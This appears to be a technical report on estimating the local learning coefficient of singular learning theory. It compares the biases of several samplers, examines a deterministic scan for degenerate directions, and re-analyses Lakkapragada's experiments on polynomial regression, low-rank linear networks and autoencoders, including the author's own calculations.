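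The two adaptive samplers fail differently when the step size is too large. Beyond a certain step size, RMSPropSGLD returns estimates orders of magnitude above the theoretical maximum of half the parameter count, and its recorded loss spikes sharply. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, and its loss curve doesn't clearly show the problem. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSPropSGLD because its abrupt failure is easy to notice. In most networks nobody knows the correct LLC, so an obvious breakdown is the only warning available. They also found RMSPropSGLD more stable than SGLD on a small language model.

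Sampling fails visibly only when the steps are too large, so a researcher has to check separately that the run is long enough.

### Special and generic optima produce different errors

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared special and generic optima on the small networks in the generic class. Every sampler's estimates varied more at the special optima.

| Sampler | At special optima | At generic optima |
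|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low, with more spread | Accurate |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | Similar accuracy, with more spread | Accurate |
| RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD | Little or no overestimation | Consistently too high, with little spread |

These results show each sampler at its best, because Hitchcock and Hoogland chose the step size that gave the most accurate estimates on average. They could do this only because they knew the correct answers.

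The shape of the loss offers an explanation for SGLD's low estimates at special optima. Suppose that the true map is zero, so that a special optimum has every matrix equal to zero. The loss is then completely flat at first: the gradient is zero, and only the added noise moves the weights. The loss rises noticeably only after the weights in all the matrices have moved away from zero. If they move freely for t steps of size ε, the estimate based on the loss at that moment is on average

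½ nβ d (dεt)^N,

for N matrices of width d, with inputs and noise of variance 1 (own calculation). Once the estimate approaches λ, the loss starts to hold the weights back and the formula no longer applies.

With n = 1,000,000, a step size of 10⁻⁷ and two 20 × 20 matrices, the formula reaches the correct value of 150 after about 7,200 steps. With five such matrices, the correct value is 120, but the formula gives only about 7 after 50,000 steps. A run long enough for a shallow network can therefore be far too short for a deeper one of the same width. The power N also magnifies small differences between runs, which would help to explain the larger spread at special optima.

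Larger steps would let the weights spread faster, but the true rank is usually above zero, so most special optima also have steep directions that limit the step size. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that larger steps at special optima caused more numerical failures without making SGLD much more accurate. By the calculation above, taking many more steps of the same size should help.

The multiplicity explains very little of the shortfall. The estimator leaves out the log log n term of the free energy, which lowers the ideal estimate by about (m − 1)/log(nβ). With at most five matrices, m is at most 7, so the reduction is at most 0.54, while λ is around 300 for a network of typical width in this class (own calculation). The shortfall is therefore mostly a failure of the sampler, and this test gives no evidence against the theory or the ideal estimator.

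Nobody has explained why the adaptive samplers overestimate at generic optima. Steps that are too large would have this effect, and it would be stronger at generic optima because more directions there are steep. But Hitchcock and Hoogland tuned the step size for accuracy, which should have removed such an error unless they tried too few values. The adaptive steps may instead change the density that the sampler draws from. Repeating the run won't reveal the problem, because the estimates agree with one another and are all too high.

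SGHMC and SGNHT did best on these small networks across both kinds of optimum, but RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD did better at special optima of larger networks. There are no results for generic optima of larger networks, because Hitchcock and Hoogland's method of finding the exact LLC becomes too slow. Their recommendation of RMSPropSGLD is thus based on results at the most degenerate optima, and a sampler's bias can differ between the two kinds of optimum, as it did on the small networks. When someone tracks the LLC during training, a change in the estimate could therefore be partly due to a change in the sampler's error.

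### Measuring degeneracy without a sampler

Sampling gives one number for a whole neighbourhood. In the preprint *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), Tejas Shirodkar instead looks for individual dead directions, in which the Fisher information vanishes, and measures how flat the loss is along each one.

If the excess loss rises as t^(2k) with the distance t along a direction, the direction has order k. An ordinary quadratic direction has order 1. The Fisher information along the direction then grows as t^(2(k−1)), so a plot of its logarithm against log t is a straight line with slope 2(k − 1). The method has three steps:

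1. Find a candidate direction from the statistics of each layer's inputs and gradients.
2. Move the weights along it from the trained checkpoint, without further training, and record the Fisher information at each distance.
3. Fit the slope over the range where the points lie on a straight line, and convert it to k. A direction of order k by itself contributes 1/(2k) to the learning coefficient.

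For a linear network with N matrices, theory predicts that a direction in which all the matrices have collapsed to zero has order N, because their product then grows as t^N. Shirodkar trained linear networks of depths 3, 4 and 5 on targets of reduced rank until one direction had collapsed, and measured orders of 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07. In small nonlinear networks with a deliberately disabled hidden unit, the method returned the predicted orders of 2, 3 and 4 for three different activation functions. The loss in these nonlinear networks can be flatter than quadratic along a whole surface of optima, a case the linear benchmark doesn't cover.

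The orders alone don't determine λ, which also depends on how the surfaces of optima meet. For a network with two scalar weights and a target of zero, the loss is w₁²w₂²/2. Setting both weights to t gives a loss of t⁴/2, so the order k is 2 and 1/(2k) = 1/4. But λ is 1/2, because the optima form two crossing lines, and the loss rises quadratically away from them except at the crossing. Contributions from independent directions add up, while at a simple crossing of surfaces, such as coordinate axes, λ is the smallest contribution.

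Shirodkar applied these rules to twelve test cases with known answers, including simple crossings, sums of independent terms, combinations of the two, and linear networks of width 1 with two to five weights. In all twelve, the assembled λ and m match the exact values, including Aoyagi's for the linear networks, to machine precision. For a network of N single-number weights and a zero target, the optima form N crossing hyperplanes, so λ = 1/2 and m = N.

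This procedure fails on wider linear networks, because their optima are defined by the ranks of matrices, and the surfaces where these ranks change don't line up with the individual weights. The smallest example is a pair of 2 × 2 matrices with AB = 0. At A = B = 0, changing any one of the eight weights leaves the product at zero, so a scan along each coordinate finds no rise. A line in a random direction has order 2 and gives 1/4. Adding eight such contributions gives 2, and taking the smallest gives 1/4, but the LLC is 3/2 (own calculation). The orders are correct and the error comes from combining them, so measuring them more precisely would not help.

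Shirodkar offers three partial remedies. The first calculates lower and upper bounds on λ, and the exact value lies between them in every case tried, including trained networks with widths 20, h, h and 20 for h up to 128. The second detects that the optima are of this difficult kind and recovers the network's depth. The third is a special rule for products of matrices, which gives the exact coefficient in all five cases tested, each with at most three matrices. There is still no general method for an arbitrary set of optima defined by rank conditions.

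For linear networks, Aoyagi's formula and the rank patterns already provide these values, so the scan is useful mainly as a check on the structure behind them. It is deterministic and needs no sampler tuning, but it can only measure directions that the first step finds, and the checkpoint must already lie at the singularity. The scan could also help diagnose a sampler. If SGLD gives a low estimate at weights where the scan finds directions of high order, the run may have been too short for the weights to leave the flat region. Shirodkar still considers sampling the practical choice for obtaining a single coefficient for a large network.

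## Why polynomial regression gives estimates below half the parameter count

Polynomial regression should be the easiest of the three families, because its λ is half the number of coefficients. Lakkapragada measured values below this. The estimator's penalty is enough to produce such low values, and the model is regular on every interval, contrary to Lakkapragada's conclusion that restricting the inputs to an interval makes it singular.

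### The prediction

A polynomial regressor of degree k predicts y = a₀ + a₁x + … + a_k x^k. The curve bends, but the output is linear in the coefficients. If the noise has variance 1 and the coefficients are off by δ₀, …, δ_k, the excess loss is

½ E[(δ₀ + δ₁x + … + δ_k x^k)²] = ½ Σ δᵢδⱼ E[x^(i+j)].

This is exactly quadratic in the coefficients. The averages E[x^(i+j)] form a (k + 1) × (k + 1) matrix M, which is the model's Fisher information, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures h. If they are all positive, each of the k + 1 directions contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ = (k + 1)/2 and m = 1. The exercise set *Singular learning theory* has readers check the degree-one case, a straight line with slope and intercept.

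Lakkapragada gives the prediction as d/2, where d is the degree. The standard theorem also gives d/2, but there d is the number of parameters, which is one more than the degree. The shared notation probably explains the error. At degree 1000 the difference is negligible (500 instead of 500.5), but at degree 1 the formula gives 0.5 when the correct value is 1.

### The experiment

The paper is mainly about grokking, which is when a network that has only memorised its training data suddenly starts to generalise. Its first half tests whether the drop in free energy predicts how long the transition takes. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. The relationship had the expected sign but fit the data poorly, and a second test on another kind of toy network was inconclusive.

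The second half contains the tests on the three model families. Panickssery and Vaintrob's 2023 hackathon project, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, inspired these tests. For each family, Lakkapragada generates data that the model can fit perfectly, trains a new model until it converges, and estimates the LLC at the trained weights.

For the polynomials, he chose twenty degrees between 1 and 1000 and drew the true coefficients from [−1, 1]. Each dataset had 500 samples, with inputs from [−1, 1], [−0.75, 0.75] or [−0.5, 0.5]. Larger inputs would have caused numerical trouble, since 1.1 to the power 1000 is about 10⁴¹. He repeated the procedure ten times for each degree and interval. SGLD ran for 2,000 steps of size 0.001 with a localisation strength of γ = 1.

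The estimates were below half the degree on all three intervals, and they were lower on narrower intervals. Lakkapragada plots them but gives no table or fitted curve, so the argument has to rest on these two patterns. The ten repetitions show how much the estimates vary, but any bias from the sampler's settings would affect all of them.

His explanation is that a polynomial regressor is regular when its input can be any real number, but not when the input is confined to an interval. Two polynomials with different coefficients might then agree on the whole interval, which would make the parameters non-identifiable and lower the LLC. A narrower interval would allow more such pairs. If this were right, it would matter well beyond polynomials, because most real-world inputs are bounded. He suggests looking for the same effect in image models, whose pixel intensities lie between 0 and 255.

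### Why a bounded interval leaves the model regular

The proposed coincidences cannot occur, because two different polynomials of degree at most k cannot agree on a whole interval. Their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most k, so it has at most k roots, and even a short interval contains infinitely many points.

The same fact shows that the Fisher information is positive definite. For any nonzero error δ, the excess loss is half the average of a squared polynomial that has at most k zeros. This average is positive if the inputs have a continuous distribution on the interval. An exercise in *Singular learning theory* is to prove that λ is at least half the rank of the Fisher information. Here the rank is k + 1, so λ cannot be below (k + 1)/2 on any interval.

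A change of variables independently shows that the LLC is the same for all three input intervals. Halving the inputs, from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5], has the same effect as dividing the coefficient of x by 2, the coefficient of x² by 4, and so on. This is a smooth, invertible change of parameters, and Lau and colleagues prove that such changes leave the LLC unchanged. The three intervals therefore give the same model in different coordinates. Any systematic difference between the estimates must come from the estimator, which depends on the coordinates because its penalty is the same for a unit change in any coefficient.

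Lakkapragada's mechanism does work when the inputs take only finitely many values. If a pixel intensity is a whole number from 0 to 255, it has 256 possible values, and for any polynomial of degree 256 or more, another polynomial with different coefficients gives the same output at all of them. λ then stops growing at 128 (own calculation). This limit depends on the number of distinct inputs, not the width of their range.

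### How the penalty lowers the estimate

The intuition behind his explanation is partly right. On [−0.5, 0.5], x¹⁰ never exceeds 0.001, so changing its coefficient by 1 hardly affects the predictions. The coefficient is identifiable in principle, but with 500 samples it is nearly irrelevant. The excess loss has a small positive curvature along this coefficient, and the estimator undercounts directions with small curvature.

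Because the loss is exactly quadratic, the formula for the ideal estimator, λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh/(nβh + γ), holds without approximation. For a quadratic polynomial with inputs spread uniformly over [−a, a], the matrix of moments is

| | 1 | x | x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | a²/3 |
| x | 0 | a²/3 | 0 |
| x² | a²/3 | 0 | a⁴/5 |

With n = 500, γ = 1 and noise of variance 1, nβ is 80.5. The next table lists the eigenvalues and their contributions to the estimate (own calculation). The correct value is 1.5 in every row.

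| Interval | Eigenvalues of M | Contributions | Ideal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 1.121, 0.333, 0.0793 | 0.495, 0.482, 0.432 | 1.41 |
| [−0.75, 0.75] | 1.036, 0.188, 0.0271 | 0.494, 0.469, 0.343 | 1.31 |
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 1.007, 0.083, 0.0055 | 0.494, 0.435, 0.154 | 1.08 |

The calculation involves no singularity, but its estimates are all below (k + 1)/2 and fall as the interval narrows, the same pattern Lakkapragada found.

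The shortfall becomes very large at higher degrees. This table uses the same settings (own calculation). The entries for degrees 100 and 1000 on [−1, 1] are extrapolated from degree 10 using the theoretical growth rate.

| Degree | Correct λ | [−1, 1] | [−0.75, 0.75] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.93 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
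| 10 | 5.5 | 2.29 | 1.53 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 50.5 | about 3.5 | 1.53 | 1.10 |
| 1000 | 500.5 | about 4.8 | 1.53 | 1.10 |

As the degree increases, the ideal estimate levels off almost at once on the two narrower intervals and grows by only about 1.3 per tenfold increase in degree on [−1, 1]. These values assume a perfectly uniform spread of inputs, and random variation among 500 actual inputs can only lower them on average. If the penalty causes the low estimates, the curves in Lakkapragada's plot should be nearly flat at high degree, hundreds of units below the prediction.

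### Two reasons for the small curvatures

Powers of x are nearly collinear, meaning that one is almost a multiple of another. For example, x¹⁰ and x¹² have a cosine similarity of 0.996 when the inputs are uniform on [−1, 1], where 1 would mean they were proportional. If the coefficient of one rises and the coefficient of the other falls to compensate, the curve hardly changes, so the loss is nearly flat in that direction.

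Collinearity can't explain why the estimate depends on the interval, though, because the cosine is the same on every interval centred on zero. The size of the powers does change with the interval. The average of x²⁰ is 0.048 on [−1, 1] and 0.00000005 on [−0.5, 0.5].

We can separate the two effects by calculating the estimate as if the powers kept their sizes but were perpendicular to each other. For degree 10 on [−1, 1], this estimate is 4.86. Collinearity lowers it to 2.29, so it causes most of the shortfall from 5.5. On [−0.5, 0.5], the perpendicular estimate is only 1.28, and collinearity lowers it slightly, to 1.10 (own calculation).

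Numerical analysts have known for decades that powers of x form an ill-conditioned basis. *Smallest Eigenvalue of Large Hankel Matrices at Critical Point* (2018) quotes a law of Widom and Wilf that, for inputs on a bounded interval, the smallest eigenvalue of the moment matrix behaves like A√N·B^N as the degree N grows. For uniform inputs, each extra degree eventually divides the smallest eigenvalue by about 5.8 on [−1, 1], by 9 on [−0.75, 0.75] and by 18 on [−0.5, 0.5] (own calculation). On [0, 1] the factor is about 34, by a formula in *The Smallest Eigenvalue of Large Hankel Matrices* (2018).

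Choosing better inputs doesn't solve the problem. *Vandermonde Matrices with Nodes in the Unit Disk and the Large Sieve* (2017) cites a lower bound by Beckermann that holds for any real, nonzero inputs when there are as many samples as coefficients. For a degree-10 polynomial fitted to eleven samples, the bound implies that the steepest curvature is at least 7.5 million times the flattest (own calculation). *On the conditioning of polynomial histopolation* (2025), which fits polynomials to averages over segments instead of values at points, finds the same exponential growth and proves that it is intrinsic to the basis of powers.

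### What the low estimates measure

A low estimate here is wrong as a value of λ, but it does indicate how many coefficients the data constrain. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) discusses David MacKay's definition of a model's effective dimension, the sum of h/(h + ε) over the curvatures h of the loss. If ε = γ/(nβ), the ideal estimator for a quadratic loss is exactly half of this effective dimension. An estimate of 1.10 for a polynomial of degree 1000 on [−0.5, 0.5] therefore means that the data constrain the equivalent of about 2.2 coefficients at this temperature and with this penalty. In that limited sense, Lakkapragada is right that a narrow domain makes the model simpler. Unlike λ, however, the effective dimension depends on n, γ and the choice of basis.

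The penalty can also hide curvature in much larger models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) estimated the coefficient within a subspace of a network's weights where a regular minimum would give 4. The estimates were 0.00057 for the direction of interest and 0.000057 for a random comparison. The paper's explanation is that the penalty overwhelmed the tiny curvatures, so the absolute size of the estimates cannot show whether the minimum is regular or singular.

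### Other possible causes

The sampler should add little error in the polynomial experiment. On [−1, 1], the largest curvature stays below π/2 at every degree, so steps of 0.001 are stable. With full gradients and the loss taken at step 2,000, SGLD gives 1.42 instead of 1.41 for degree 2 on [−1, 1], and 1.09 instead of 1.08 on [−0.5, 0.5]. Averaging the loss over the whole run, including the burn-in, would lower both estimates.

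Incomplete training would also lower the estimates, but only slightly. Gradient descent moves very slowly along nearly flat directions, but errors in those directions barely change the loss. For degree 2 on [−0.5, 0.5], an error of 0.5 along the flattest direction reduces the estimate by only 0.03.

The scale of the loss has a larger effect. If the code used the full squared error rather than half of it, the last estimate would be 1.20 instead of 1.08, and the curves would shift but keep their general shape (own calculations).

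The sample size also limits the estimates at high degrees. With 500 samples, the sample loss can curve in at most 500 directions, so above degree 499 some directions are exactly flat. At degree 1000 there are 501 of them. Even an estimator without a penalty could then return at most 250, because the sample loss is singular although the expected loss is not. If Lakkapragada spaced his degrees evenly on a logarithmic scale, this limit affects only the top two, 695 and 1000. With γ = 1 it makes almost no difference, since the penalty has already removed nearly everything that the flat directions could contribute. Without the penalty, it would be the main reason for low estimates at these degrees.

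### Experiments that would decide between the explanations

If an interval made some coefficients redundant, they would remain redundant in any basis, with any amount of data and any γ. The penalty explanation instead predicts that the estimate will rise, and by how much. The table gives the ideal estimates for inputs on [−0.5, 0.5], with one setting changed at a time (own calculation).

| Change to the experiment | Degree 2 | Degree 10 |
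|---|---|---|
| None (n = 500, γ = 1) | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| n = 10,000 | 1.42 | Below 2.1 |
| n = 1,000,000 | 1.50 | Below 3.4 |
| γ = 0.01 | 1.49 | Below 2.7 |
| Orthonormal basis | 1.48 | 5.43 |
| Correct λ | 1.5 | 5.5 |

The best of these tests is to change the basis by replacing the powers of x with orthogonal polynomials that each have an average square of 1. The model can still represent exactly the same functions, but M becomes the identity matrix, so every curvature equals 1. The ideal estimate is then 0.988 × (k + 1)/2 on all three intervals.

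Legendre polynomials, rescaled to the interval, have this property for uniform inputs, but only approximately for a random sample, and the approximation worsens as the degree rises. *On the exponential rate of the condition number of Fourier submatrices* (2026) shows that the conditioning depends on how well the inputs match the distribution for which the polynomials are orthogonal. Constructing the basis from the 500 inputs themselves is safer and works up to degree 499. *Stable High-Order Interpolation on the Grassmann Manifold by Maximum-Volume Coordinates* (2026) does this for equally spaced points on [−1, 1] using Arnoldi orthogonalisation. For 40 points, the condition number (the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value) falls from 7 × 10¹⁷ to 1.00.

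Increasing the sample size n corrects the underestimate only at low degrees. At degree 10 on [−0.5, 0.5], it would take on the order of 10¹³ samples for the flattest direction to contribute even half of what it should.

Reducing γ has fewer drawbacks but requires longer runs. With γ = 0.01 and the original 2,000 steps, the estimate would reach only about 1.30 at degree 2, because the sampler would not have time to spread along the flattest direction. It needs about 20,000 steps. Lau and colleagues recommend values of γ between 1 and 10 when a sampler has problems, so the original choice was not unusual, but smaller values are practical. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used γ = 0.01 on transformers, with nβ = 30 and 4,000 steps per chain.

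The existing data allow a test of the penalty explanation at the lowest degrees, where it predicts estimates above half the degree. At degree 1, it predicts estimates between 0.93 and 0.98, while Lakkapragada's formula gives 0.5. He says that the estimates are below the theoretical value on every interval, but an exception at degree 1 or 2 would not be visible on an axis that runs to degree 1000. If the estimates at degree 1 really are below 0.5, the penalty cannot be the whole explanation, and the next thing to examine would be the scale of the loss or the sampler's code.

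Lakkapragada also mentions estimating the LLC of a linear regressor built from sine and cosine waves, but doesn't present the result. These functions are orthogonal over a full period, so if his inputs covered one, comparing that estimate with half the number of coefficients would be a similar test.

### Polynomial models that are singular

Polynomial regression is regular because each coefficient is a free parameter, whereas a model whose output is a polynomial in its weights can be singular, even if it can only fit linear functions.

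The model y = w³x is the regression version of the normal model with mean μ³, and its λ is also 1/6 when the true slope is zero and 1/2 otherwise. The interval changes the loss only by a constant factor, E[x²], so it doesn't affect λ here either.

Lau and colleagues use a similar construction to show that a low λ need not mean a simple function. Their model has one weight w between 0 and 1 and outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function such as the identity and f₂ is a complicated one such as a random lookup table. λ is 1/2 at f₁. At f₂, where w = 0, the excess loss grows as w¹⁶, so λ is 1/16. When the two functions fit equally well, the Bayesian posterior therefore favours the complicated one, because a wider range of weights produces nearly the same function.

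The model y = abx is the smallest linear network with two weight matrices. When the true slope is zero, λ = 1/2 and the multiplicity m is 2. When the slope is not zero, the perfect fits form a smooth curve and the loss rises quadratically away from it, so λ is still 1/2 but m = 1. The two cases differ only in m, which the estimator does not return.

The small networks of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues raise the power of the weights much further. With L layers and an activation function that raises its input to the power r, every coefficient they computed fits the formula

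λ = 3(r − 1)/(4(r^L − 1)).

The L layers together raise the weights to the total power 1 + r + … + r^(L−1), which equals (r^L − 1)/(r − 1). The formula is the one-layer value, 3/4, divided by this power (own observation). For five layers and squaring (r = 2), the power is 31, which gives 3/124. A higher degree in x increases λ because it adds free coefficients, while a higher degree in the weights reduces λ because it flattens the loss.

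These models would test an estimator on losses that polynomial regression cannot produce. The table gives the ideal estimates for γ = 1 and uniform inputs on [−1, 1], ignoring noise in the data (own calculation).

| Model, true slope zero | Half the parameter count | λ | m | Ideal estimate, n = 500 | Ideal estimate, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = wx | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
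| y = w³x | 0.5 | 0.167 | 1 | 0.146 | 0.164 |
| y = abx | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The estimate for y = abx is the furthest from λ and improves slowly, mainly because the estimator ignores the multiplicity. At n = 500 it is 40% too low, and a change of basis would not fix that. A smaller γ would not remove the error either, because the sampler would spend more time far out along the two axes, where the loss is nearly zero.

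## Growth with rank in low-rank linear networks and autoencoders

Unlike the polynomials, Lakkapragada's linear networks gave estimates close to the theoretical curve. They have d = 100 inputs and outputs and a hidden width H equal to the true rank r, so λ = r(2d − r)/2, or −0.5r² + 100r. Lakkapragada estimated the LLC at twenty evenly spaced ranks from 1 to 100 and fitted a quadratic with the terms −0.429r² + 87.342r, which he considers a clean match.

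The fitted curve matches the exact one in shape, peaking at rank 101.8 rather than 100. Half the parameter count, by contrast, grows linearly with rank and reaches 10,000 at rank 100, more than twice the fitted value. But the fitted curve is lower than the exact one at every rank (own calculation, omitting the fit's constant term, which Lakkapragada's text does not give).

| Rank r | Exact λ | Fitted curve | Shortfall |
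|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5 | 86.9 | 12.7% |
| 25 | 2187.5 | 1915.4 | 12.4% |
| 50 | 3750 | 3294.6 | 12.1% |
| 75 | 4687.5 | 4137.5 | 11.7% |
| 100 | 5000 | 4444.2 | 11.1% |

The missing constant is unlikely to explain the gap. It would have to be about 455 to match at rank 50, but adding 455 to the curve would give 542 at rank 1, where λ is 99.5.

### Possible causes of the shortfall

We can rule out a wrong reference value, because every perfect fit has the same LLC and a multiplicity of 1 when H = r.

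Incomplete training is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Stopping at an excess loss of Δ lowers the estimate by about nβΔ. With 500 samples, as in the polynomial experiment, nβ is 80.5, so a shortfall of 455 would require an excess loss of about 5.7. If the true map has 50 singular values of 1 and the inputs have variance 1, a network that always outputs zero has a loss of only 25. Training would have had to stop with almost a quarter of that loss remaining, but Lakkapragada trained to convergence.

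The sampler ran for 2,000 steps of size 0.001, which is long enough for any direction with a curvature of at least 0.1. Discretisation error would not explain a low estimate, because large steps raise the estimate.

The penalty explained the low polynomial estimates, but it should matter less here. It lowers the estimate for a rank-1 map by under 1% when the singular value is 2, and by 8% when the singular value is 10 and the software averages the squared error over the 100 outputs instead of taking half the sum (own calculations). Lakkapragada doesn't say which form of the loss he sampled with, or how large the true maps were.

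The size of the true map may be the most important unknown, because a singular value can be too small for the estimator to detect.

### Nearly undetectable rank

Rank measures difficulty well only if every singular value is large enough to detect from the data. λ depends on the exact rank, but a small enough singular value has the same effect as zero on an estimate from n samples.

Rank 1 is simple enough to work out. Suppose the true map has one singular value s, the inputs have variance 1, and H = 1. Leaving out the penalty and small corrections, the ideal estimator for large d is

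λ̂ ≈ (d + nβs²)/2 if s is below √(d/nβ), and λ̂ ≈ d if s is above it

Below the threshold, the flattened posterior mostly contains maps unrelated to the true one. The first term, d/2, is the learning coefficient for a zero map. The second is the excess loss from missing the true direction, which the estimator includes because it measures loss relative to a perfect fit. By my own calculation, the estimate therefore rises smoothly from 50 to 100 as s grows from zero to the threshold.

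| Samples n | Threshold for the estimator, √(d/nβ) | Threshold for the data, √(d/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.11 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.037 | 0.010 |

The last column gives roughly the smallest singular value that an ordinary analysis of the same data can distinguish from noise of variance 1. The estimator's threshold is higher by a factor of √(log n) because the estimator samples from a flattened posterior, in which the data have less weight.

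At n = 500, a singular value of 0.96 would give an estimate of 86.9 at rank 1, the value on Lakkapragada's fitted curve. To extend this to higher ranks, one can expand the ideal estimator to second order in the size of the true map. If the squared singular values have the same average at every rank, the shortfall stays between 12% and 14% up to rank 75 (own calculation). At rank 100, where the expansion is least reliable, it gives 7% and the fit gives 11%. Nearly undetectable rank could therefore explain both the size of the shortfall and why it hardly varies with rank. The calculation doesn't prove this, because it sets the unreported scale of the maps to match the fit at rank 1.

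A second experiment could test this explanation by tripling the true map or using 10,000 samples. If the explanation is right, either change should remove most of the shortfall at low ranks. If a 12% shortfall remained, the sampler or the code would be the more likely cause.

Generating the true map at random makes the problem worse at high rank. Suppose the map is the product of a 100 × r and an r × 100 matrix with independent Gaussian entries. At rank 10, its singular values typically lie between about 0.5 and 1.7 times a common scale. At rank 100, they range from almost zero to 2.6 times their root mean square, and about two fifths are below 0.41 times that value (own calculation), so the last units of rank are much harder to detect than the first. An experimenter can avoid this by building the map from random rotations and giving every nonzero singular value the same size.

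With a fixed hidden width of 100, small singular values have a larger effect. A map with ten singular values of 1 and ninety of 0.001 has rank 100, so λ = 5000. With 10,000 samples, the estimator can detect only the ten large ones, so its estimate should be near 3987.5, the value for rank 10. This 20% error would come from the finite sample, so a better sampler would not remove it.

### A stronger test with spare hidden width

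Lakkapragada derives his prediction by treating the network as a regular model on the set of rank-r matrices, which works because H = r. Halving the number of directions in which the loss curves at w* would therefore give exactly the right answer. The experiment shows that the estimator ignores flat directions, but it can't show whether the estimator handles points where surfaces of perfect fits cross.

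A test of this requires a hidden width greater than the rank. The test also depends on where sampling starts, so the table compares three starting points for a true map of rank 50 (own calculation).

| Hidden width | Ranks of the two matrices | Half the parameter count | Half the number of curved directions | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 and 50 | 5,000 | 3750 | 3750 |
| 100 | 75 and 75 | 10,000 | 4687.5 | 4687.5 |
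| 100 | 50 and 50 | 10,000 | 3750 | 4687.5 |

Only the last row distinguishes the LLC from a count of curved directions. That row starts from an optimum where the spare half of the hidden layer has zero incoming and outgoing weights. The loss there is flat to second order in the spare weights, and they contribute 937.5 to the LLC only through products of two of them.

Training is unlikely to find such a point unless the initial weights are tiny. Gradient descent with small steps nearly conserves the matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂. If the target is the zero map, the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues this matrix has initially determine the final ranks of W₁ and W₂, respectively. Two random 100 × 100 weight matrices of similar scale give about 50 positive and 50 negative eigenvalues, so training ends at a smooth point with an LLC of about 3750. If W₁ starts much larger than W₂, it ends with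 most of the total rank, and the LLC moves towards 5000 (own calculation).

The experimenter should therefore construct the special optimum directly, as Hitchcock and Hoogland do. Their benchmark includes spare width, but its networks vary in width and depth as well as rank. Keeping d and H at 100 and changing only r would show whether estimates follow the slower growth from 3750 to 5000. The test would take little compute, because with Lakkapragada's step size and n = 500, the spare weights would leave the flat region in about 14 steps (own calculation).

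### The autoencoder experiment

Lakkapragada generated each autoencoder input as x = Az, where A is a 100 × r matrix and z is a vector of r independent standard normal numbers, so that the inputs lie in an r-dimensional subspace. The ReLU encoder has layers of width 100, 128 and r, and the ReLU decoder has layers of width r, 128 and 100. He trained the networks to minimise the mean squared error between output and input.

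The estimated LLC grew linearly, with an R² of 0.998, meaning that a straight line accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the estimates. Lakkapragada found this surprising because the networks are singular, and he knew of no comparable scaling result. *Experiments to understand singular learning theory*, a LessWrong summary of the same experiments, makes the stronger claim that the result does not match what one would expect from the theory, because linear growth is typical of regular models. It suggests a possible link to nonlinear principal component analysis but offers no firm explanation.

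But linear growth of λ is consistent with singular learning theory. The low-rank linear network behaves like a regular model with redundant coordinates, yet its λ grows quadratically. Modular addition networks are singular, and Lakkapragada himself cites *investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* for their linear growth. The growth law depends on how many independent requirements each step in difficulty adds, and in a singular model that number can stay constant, which makes λ grow linearly.

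### A linear autoencoder as a benchmark

Removing the ReLU activations and the two layers of 128 units leaves an autoencoder whose λ we can derive. This derivation is the report's own. The encoder W₁ is an r × d matrix, the decoder W₂ is d × r, and the output is W₂W₁x. Since x = Az, half the expected squared error is

½‖W₂W₁A − A‖².

The weights affect the loss only through the d × r matrix W₂W₁A. The r × r matrix C = W₁A describes how the encoder acts on the subspace of the data. A perfect fit requires W₂C = A, so C must be invertible if A has rank r.

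Near a perfect fit, one can therefore use the dr entries of P = W₂C as coordinates in place of the entries of W₂. The loss becomes ½‖P − A‖², a sum of dr squares. The remaining dr parameters, those in W₁, no longer affect it. So

λ = dr/2 = 50r, with m = 1.

This is a quarter of the parameter count at every rank. Aoyagi's formula gives the same value for r inputs, d outputs and a true map of rank r. Her proof assumes that the inputs fill a region of the input space. Since x does not, one has to apply the formula to z.

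A linear autoencoder with widths 100, 128, r, 128 and 100 also has λ = 50r. Measured in z, its input layer has width r, which equals the true rank, so the other layers leave λ unchanged as long as none is narrower than r. Bias vectors add 50 to λ at every rank. A bottleneck fixed at 100 units would give the same λ at each r, so the growth comes from the data and not from the widening bottleneck.

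With inputs that fill all 100 dimensions, the low-rank network has to learn r(2d − r) numbers, which we can split as

r(2d − r) = dr + r(d − r).

The dr numbers describe what the map does on an r-dimensional subspace of the inputs, and the other r(d − r) describe what it does in the remaining d − r input directions. If all the data lie in the subspace, no sample has a component in those directions, so the r(d − r) term, which contains the whole quadratic part, drops out.

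| Rank r | λ, inputs fill 100 dimensions | λ, inputs fill r dimensions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 950 | 500 | 450 |
| 25 | 2187.5 | 1250 | 937.5 |
| 50 | 3750 | 2500 | 1250 |
| 75 | 4687.5 | 3750 | 937.5 |
| 100 | 5000 | 5000 | 0 |

### What the straight line can establish

The R² of 0.998 does rule out some alternatives. If Lakkapragada used the same twenty ranks as for the linear networks, a line fitted to the full-input quadratic would have an R² of 0.93. For a line with a slope near 50, an R² of 0.998 allows a quadratic coefficient of at most 0.084, a sixth of the coefficient in the full-input quadratic (own calculations).

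A linear fit does not rule out parameter counting, because the ReLU autoencoder with biases has 25,956 + 257r parameters, and half that count is also linear in r. Parameter counting predicts a slope of 128.5 and an intercept of 12,978, while the linear benchmark predicts a slope of 50 and an intercept of 50 (own calculation). Lakkapragada's text gives the R² but not the fitted slope or intercept, which would be much more informative.

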